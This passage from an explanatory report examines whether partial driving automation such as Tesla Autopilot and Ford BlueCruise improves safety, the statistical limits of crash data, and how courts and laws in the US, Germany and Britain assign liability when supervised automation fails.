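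Low use also means the study could easily miss a real effect. A system that prevented a quarter of crashes while it was on would lower the total by only about 7%, and one that caused a quarter more would raise it by the same amount. Either result would fit well within the BMW interval. The evidence supports IIHS's conclusion that nobody has shown a safety benefit, but it doesn't rule out a benefit or some harm.

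IIHS's president, David Harkey, calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a reasonable description of these early systems, which required hands on the wheel. Newer ones may be better, and hands-free driving may bring new risks. Cicchino cites two studies of Super Cruise, which is hands-free. One found no meaningful difference in crash risk between GM cars with and without it. The other found that hard braking was less common with the system on than in manual driving under similar conditions.

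The evidence for the emergency features is much stronger. Cicchino found that warning and emergency braking roughly halved the Rogue's rear-end crash rate on highways, in line with studies of other makes. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a newer study of 2015–23 Mazdas, in which the benefits grew as the cars gained more of these features and better versions of them. Bundles of features reduced claims by up to 39%, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026). A partly automated car may therefore be safer, mainly because of features that also work when the automation is off.

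Partial automation's potential to prevent crashes is also limited. In 2021 only 6% of police-reported US crashes were unintended lane departures or rear-end collisions on interstates. Even a perfect system that drivers used for half their interstate miles could prevent no more than about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

### Tesla's published crash rates

The benefit looks far larger in Tesla's own figures. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, and a US average of one per 702,000 miles. By these numbers, Autopilot is nine times as safe as average driving and more than six times as safe as driving a Tesla without it.

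The comparison with the US average is the weaker of the two. Many older American cars lack emergency braking, which Teslas have, and Tesla's customers differ from other drivers in age and income. Tesla also counts crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national figures draw on police reports. NHTSA found that an airbag deploys in only 18% of police-reported crashes, so a count of airbag crashes will be much lower than a count of all police-reported crashes.

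Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes most of these problems but leaves the difference in roads. Interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes, according to Cicchino. The crash rate per mile on interstates, relative to other roads, was therefore

(10 / 26) / (90 / 74) ≈ 0.32

If drivers used Autopilot only on interstates and drove by hand everywhere else, a system with no effect on safety would appear about three times as safe as driving by hand. Correcting for this would reduce Tesla's factor of 6.4 to about 2. The proper correction is smaller, because people also drive by hand on interstates and use Autopilot elsewhere. Cicchino notes that Goodall (2024) adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

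Many drivers also switch the system off in heavy rain or difficult traffic, so manual driving covers more of the dangerous miles, even on the same highway.

Another objection is that a crash could be counted as manual if the driver grabs the wheel just before impact. Tesla replies that it counts every crash in which Autopilot was on within the last five seconds. This includes last-moment takeovers but leaves out a crash ten seconds after a takeover, when the driver may still be regaining awareness of the traffic. In Pipkorn's road experiment, drivers' attention took 15 seconds to return to normal. NHTSA's 30-second window covers such cases, but it also includes some crashes that had nothing to do with the system.

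In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate figures for Full Self-Driving. It reported one major collision per 5.1 million miles, compared with one per about 700,000 miles for US drivers in general. It also began to separate highways from other roads, which answers part of the criticism. Outsiders still can't check the results or adjust them for weather, time of day and driver without the underlying records.

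Insurers' data on Teslas suggest a more modest effect. In an early study, the Highway Loss Data Institute examined Model S claims before and after Tesla enabled Autopilot. CollisionWeek reports that the car's emergency features reduced claims for injuries and damage to other people's property, while Autopilot lowered only collision claims, which cover damage to the owner's own car. Comparing claims for a single model helps keep the cars similar, but that version of Autopilot is long obsolete.

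### How little a billion miles can tell

Dnistran reports that Ford's customers had driven one billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by autumn 2026. Deaths are so rare that even this many miles is too few to judge whether the system saves lives.

As an illustration, assume that driving by hand on such highways causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. The official rate for all US roads was 1.26 in 2023, and highways with ramps are safer than most other roads. In a billion miles, five deaths would be expected if BlueCruise made no difference. If deaths occur independently, the probability of exactly *k* deaths follows the Poisson distribution:

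*P*(*k*) = e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ / *k*!

The total would fall between 1 and 10 about 98% of the time, so any number in that range would be unremarkable. The last two columns of the table give the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| Deaths per 100 million miles by hand | Expected in a billion miles | Unremarkable range | Miles to detect a halving | Miles to detect a 20% reduction |
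|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (assumed for highways) | 5 | 1–10 | About 5 billion | About 35 billion |
| 1.26 (all US roads, 2023) | 12.6 | 6–20 | About 2 billion | About 14 billion |

Ford had reported three fatal crashes with partial automation by the end of 2025, according to the NTSB. They killed at least four people. Four deaths in a billion miles would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.1 to 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles, so BlueCruise's rate could be much lower than the one assumed for manual driving or twice as high. The uncertainty is greater than this range shows, because Ford may not know of every crash, and its customers drove some of the billion miles after 2025.

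Researchers can get more precise results by counting crashes that set off an airbag. If these happen about once per million miles, a billion miles would produce around 1,000 of them, enough to detect a change of about 9%. But airbag crashes are an imperfect guide to deaths. A system that prevented many moderate crashes by keeping its distance, but occasionally hit a stopped car at 75 mph, could reduce airbag crashes while increasing deaths.

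### The Autopilot recall and later investigations

NHTSA can act on a defect without knowing whether a system is safer overall. In August 2021 it began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after several Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It reviewed 956 crashes and analysed 467 of them in detail. In 211 of these, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In 111, the car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the automatic steering, and in 145 it left the road on a slippery surface. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and involved foreseeable misuse by the driver. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak given how freely people could use the system.

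Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The recall consisted of a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering feature away from highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update was adequate. It knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the new software, and it objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. These crashes show that the update didn't eliminate the problem. It is unclear whether the update reduced the problem, because answering that would require comparing crash rates before and after the update on the same kinds of road.

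Later investigations concern newer systems. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving in sun glare, fog and dust after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later, it began investigating cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong side of the road with the system on. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (April 2026) reported that the agency was escalating its work on Full Self-Driving after a series of crashes. NHTSA moved its BlueCruise investigation to a more advanced stage in January 2025 and began the openpilot investigation in September 2026.

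### A study that could settle the question

The most convincing study would be a randomised experiment. Carmakers can switch partial automation on or off by software, so they could give it to a randomly chosen half of a model's buyers immediately and to the others a year later. Ford already gives buyers a three-month free trial, according to Dnistran, so choosing at random who gets it first would be a small change. Emergency braking would stay on in every car.

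Researchers would then compare the two groups' highway crashes per mile, counting every crash whether or not the system was on. This way, the result wouldn't depend on whether drivers switched the system off just before impact or used it only on easy roads. Every car would report airbag crashes automatically, so crashes in both groups would be equally likely to be counted.

The experiment would have to be very large. Suppose cars have one airbag crash per million miles, a tenth of these crashes happen on highways, and drivers use the system for 40% of their highway miles. If the system prevents a quarter of crashes while it is on, the group with the system would have 10% fewer highway crashes. Detecting this reliably would take around 1.2 million cars in each group, each driven 12,000 miles over a year. Ford put just over half a million BlueCruise cars on the road in 2025, so several manufacturers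 would have to pool their data, as they already do on other questions through PARTS.

NHTSA could instead require reports of mileage by road type, with the system on and off, which would be cheaper. Researchers already compare the crash rates of driverless taxis and human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes one comparison that counted only the kinds of crash that people would typically report to the police. But a Waymo taxi drives itself on every trip, whereas the driver of a supervised car decides when to use the system, so mileage reports would remove only part of the bias.

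Even the randomised experiment would leave the effect on deaths uncertain, because at the assumed rate of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, each group would have fewer than 20 deaths on interstates during the year.

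## Who is responsible when supervision fails

Nobody has shown whether supervised systems make driving safer overall, but courts still have to assign blame after a crash. They decide whether someone committed an offence, who compensates the victims, and whether the carmaker sold a defective product. These decisions can go against different parties. For example, a jury may find the driver mostly at fault and still order the carmaker to pay far more than the driver could.

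| Arrangement | Who answers for the way the vehicle drives | Who else may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | The driver, throughout | The carmaker, if a defect or a poor warning contributed |
| Level 3 | In some countries the driver is largely protected until a takeover request, and answerable at some point after it | The vehicle's insurer, and the carmaker |
| Level 4 with nobody driving | The operator, the maker or the owner of the system, depending on the law | The vehicle's insurer, and suppliers |

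The SAE levels have no legal force of their own, so legislators and judges decide what legal consequences each level has. Texas, for example, treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. This rule covers automated trucks travelling between exchange points.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

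Many of the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) count against McGee. Autopilot's maximum speed on such roads was 45 mph, and he had exceeded that by pressing the accelerator. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed it. He knew that he was responsible for stopping at signs. He also agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, or 11 seconds at his speed. Stopping from 62 mph takes about 55 metres of hard braking, so he had about nine seconds to start braking.

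Other facts count against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres away and could no longer stop. According to the owner's manual, automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on Card Sound Road. McGee had owned the car for three months and had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On that last trip he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

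Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Beth Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obvious that a driver couldn't rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom also found that the messages on the car's screen were closer to instructions than to warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning injury or death. The manual did mention both, but McGee had never read it, and one of the plaintiffs' experts said its electronic format made the warnings hard to find. Bloom left the claims about the design and the warnings to a jury, and dismissed the claim that this particular car had left the factory with a fault.

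In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as Tesla's share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that the plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking three features that were not customary in 2019: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They add that braking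 for hazards beside the road would have caused more false alarms.

The point about false alarms is sound, but the one about custom is weaker, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017 with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways. A Cadillac with that system would not have steered itself along Card Sound Road. Its driver could still have dropped a phone while driving by hand, and the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot. According to the brief, McGee overrode every safety feature, but the two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking.

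The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applies that limit to Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, the $200 million punitive award would fall to about $128 million. But if that share is 33% of the losses, the full losses were about $129 million. The punitive award is only about 1.5 times that amount, so a limit based on the full losses would not reduce it.

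The verdict may help fewer people than its size suggests. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most states, a driver found 67% at fault would recover nothing. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's share of the blame did not bar their claims. A Florida bill to limit makers' liability for advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

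### Criminal cases against drivers

Prosecutors have mostly treated an engaged system as irrelevant to the driver's guilt. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in a Honda. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and in 2023 received two years' probation. The car's only test of whether he was supervising was whether he had a hand on the steering wheel, and a Tesla engineer testified that the sensors had registered one.

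In the other well-known case, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, had repeatedly looked down, and police said a television show was streaming on her phone. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car and had cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

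Pennsylvania charged the driver in the 2024 Philadelphia crash with homicide by vehicle while under the influence, an offence that doesn't depend on whether the car's automation was on. In all three cases, prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat but no company. This is likely because it is much easier to prove that one person looked at a phone than that a design decision by hundreds of engineers was criminally reckless.

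### California and the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

A regulator can act against a product's name without proving that the name caused a crash. On 16 December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, ruled that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla's marketing had also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

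An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV kept the judge's findings but softened the penalty, and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot". Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

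That same month, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, saying it "wrongfully and baselessly" labels the company a false advertiser (Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The suit appears to still be open. Buyers are also suing Tesla over its self-driving claims. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla wants a federal appeals court to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that nothing shows they all saw the statement at issue.

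It is uncertain how much a new name will change behaviour. A Tesla survey in Germany, cited in the Florida case, found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Even that small share would amount to many drivers. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, believed the name had misled people but conceded that she had no empirical data for this.

### Germany, Britain and Florida at the moment of handover

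At Level 3, drivers are allowed to look away from the road, so the law has to specify when they become responsible again. Germany, Britain and Florida each chose a different moment.

Germany has allowed Level 3 driving since 2017. Its road traffic act, as printed in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, counts whoever switches the system on as the driver, even while the car steers itself. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to respond. The driver must take over "unverzüglich" (immediately) when the system issues a takeover request, and must also take over without a request if it is obvious that conditions no longer suit the system.

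A paper by the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's parliament, explains that "immediately" means without culpable delay, which courts must judge case by case because there is no fixed time limit. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) had objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the draft law did not define how early a "timely" takeover request had to come. Drivers therefore cannot know how much notice to expect or exactly how much of it they may use.

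Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility more clearly. It defines the "user-in-charge" as a person who could control an authorised car but isn't doing so while it drives itself. Under the Act's second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car issues a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request, a transition period begins, and the immunity lasts until that period ends. A user-in-charge who takes control earlier is responsible as a driver from then on, but not for the results of something the car had already done, as long as they then drive as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect.

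The immunity does not cover drink-driving, unpaid tolls or tampering with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't. The user-in-charge can also commit an offence by setting off in a car that is obviously dangerous. A driver who claims the immunity has to prove that the car was driving itself and that the transition period had not run out, which will be difficult without the car's data.

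Under Florida's statute, an engaged automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator for the purposes of traffic law, whether or not a person is on board. The statute does not apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot. It provides no transition period, so the person seems to become the operator when the system disengages.

Suppose a Level 3 driver is lawfully reading when the car requests a takeover. The Act sets no length for the British transition period, so assume it is ten seconds. The following table shows how the three laws would probably treat the driver in a prosecution for bad driving.

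| What happens | Germany | Britain | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car crashes before any request | Not at fault, unless the problem was obvious | Immune | System is the operator |
| The car crashes 6 s after the request, with the driver still reading | Depends on whether the delay was culpable | Immune | System is the operator |
| The driver takes the wheel after 4 s and crashes a second later | Judged on how the driver reacted | Protected if the car caused the danger and the driver then acted carefully | Driver is the operator |
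| The car crashes 12 s after the request, with the driver still reading | Probably at fault | Immunity has normally ended | System is the operator until it disengages |

In the last row, a British driver keeps the immunity if the crash happens because the car failed to meet certain requirements of its authorisation, apparently those on coping safely when nobody takes over.

Britain's rule fits the research on takeovers best. Takeover times vary widely, and a fixed period protects all but the slowest drivers while they put down whatever they are holding. It also gives them no reason to grab the wheel before looking at the road. Germany's rule could encourage them to do that, although a sensible court would count a glance at the mirrors as part of an immediate response. Florida's rule is the easiest to exploit. If a system disengaged 1.65 seconds before impact, as Autopilot did at Key Largo,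 the person would become the operator too late for anyone to stop the car.

British drivers can't yet rely on any of this. The section of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that defines the user-in-charge was not in force when the Act passed, and as of 2025 the government aimed to bring in the full system in the second half of 2027.

The rules on compensation are simpler for victims. In Germany the vehicle's registered keeper is liable even without fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), says this leaves no gap in victims' protection, but insurers and makers still have to settle who ultimately bears the cost. Under a similar law that Britain passed in 2018, the insurer pays when a car causes a crash while driving itself, and the insurer can then claim against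 the maker.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operators of automated systems often take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. She compares them to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the passengers, because the blame they take protects the technology and the company that made it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

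The Tempe case fits this description well. Uber chose the software, disabled the automatic emergency braking and left one person to watch alone, and only that person was convicted of a crime. The Key Largo case fits less well. McGee had a clear view, nine seconds to brake and a foot on the accelerator, so he had more control over the outcome than anyone else. The jury also put a third of the blame on Tesla, so the company was not shielded from responsibility.

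The case for holding drivers responsible starts with their choice to use the system, since a driver who finds supervision too hard can steer by hand. Each time McGee used automatic steering, Tesla displayed a message telling him to be ready to take over. The driver is also the only person who can put down the phone. If the law excused inattention whenever a system was on, drivers would have less reason to watch the road, and the victims would often be strangers who never agreed to the risk.

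This argument works for things drivers choose to do, such as texting, drinking or setting off half asleep, but much less well for lapses they don't choose, such as missing a rare failure after an hour of flawless steering. Drivers can't sensibly promise to avoid such lapses. Urging Mackworth's volunteers to be attentive did not help, and on the Swedish test track some drivers who knew the car's limits and were watching the road still hit the obstacle. On a public highway, a prosecutor could have called those drivers careless.

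Drivers also can't accept a risk that nobody has explained to them. Tesla warned in its 2019 manual that above 50 mph the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle after the car ahead moved out of the way. Ford didn't mention its cruise control's comparable limit at 65 mph in its 2022 manual, so even a driver who read every page wouldn't have learned about it there. Few drivers read the whole manual, so a warning in it does more to protect the manufacturer in court than to keep people safe on the road.

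A carmaker's responsibility grows with what it knows. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit their systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to detect inattention. Tesla did not reply. Two years later its records showed that McGee had ignored the alerts 23 times in three months, and its software kept letting him turn the system back on. Cummings thought the restrictions in the 2023 recall would "probably" have suspended McGee's access before the crash. It is reasonable to blame McGee for reaching for the phone and Tesla for leaving the system available to him.

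Steering-force data can't establish whether a driver chose to be distracted or had an honest lapse, as the Gardena case showed. Gaze records like those from San Antonio can at least show whether the driver was looking at a screen. Without them, a court will tend to treat a driver who watched the road but reacted too late like one who never looked up.

### Proposals to shift liability to makers

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, have suggested that US law keep the maker responsible for a grace period of at least ten seconds after a takeover request, and longer where a reasonable driver would need it. Britain's transition period has a similar effect for criminal offences. No US state appears to have adopted such a grace period.

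A grace period would remove the maker's incentive to hand control to the driver at the last moment, when it is too late to avoid a crash. But the period starts only when the car asks the driver to take over, which doesn't happen in a silent failure, so it would not have helped the people hit in San Antonio, Philadelphia or Key Largo. For supervised systems, the law would need a different test, such as whether the car monitored the driver well enough and prevented the system's use on roads it couldn't handle. The Florida jury in effect applied such a test after the crash.

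Britain also makes a company responsible before anything goes wrong. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a summary by the law firm SHMA, explains that every authorised car must have a named entity responsible for how it drives. A vehicle that travels with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator. Using a vehicle without a driver or such an operator is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to life if someone dies. The offence would also cover someone who climbs into the back seat of a moving Level 2 car.

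Some carmakers have volunteered to pay for crashes. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz later said it would take responsibility for crashes that its Level 3 system caused while driving, provided the driver had met their obligations. In 2025 BYD promised to cover losses from its automated parking in China. These promises have cost little so far, because Volvo never sold such a system to private buyers, Mercedes-Benz has withdrawn its own, and cars park at walking pace. They also exclude the hardest cases, in which the maker and the driver disagree about whether the request to take over came in time. No major carmaker appears to have made a similar promise for supervised highway driving.

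The European Union is making it easier to sue manufacturers instead. Its revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. A European in Angulo's position would still have to show that a defect was likely, but might no longer need to explain exactly how the software failed.
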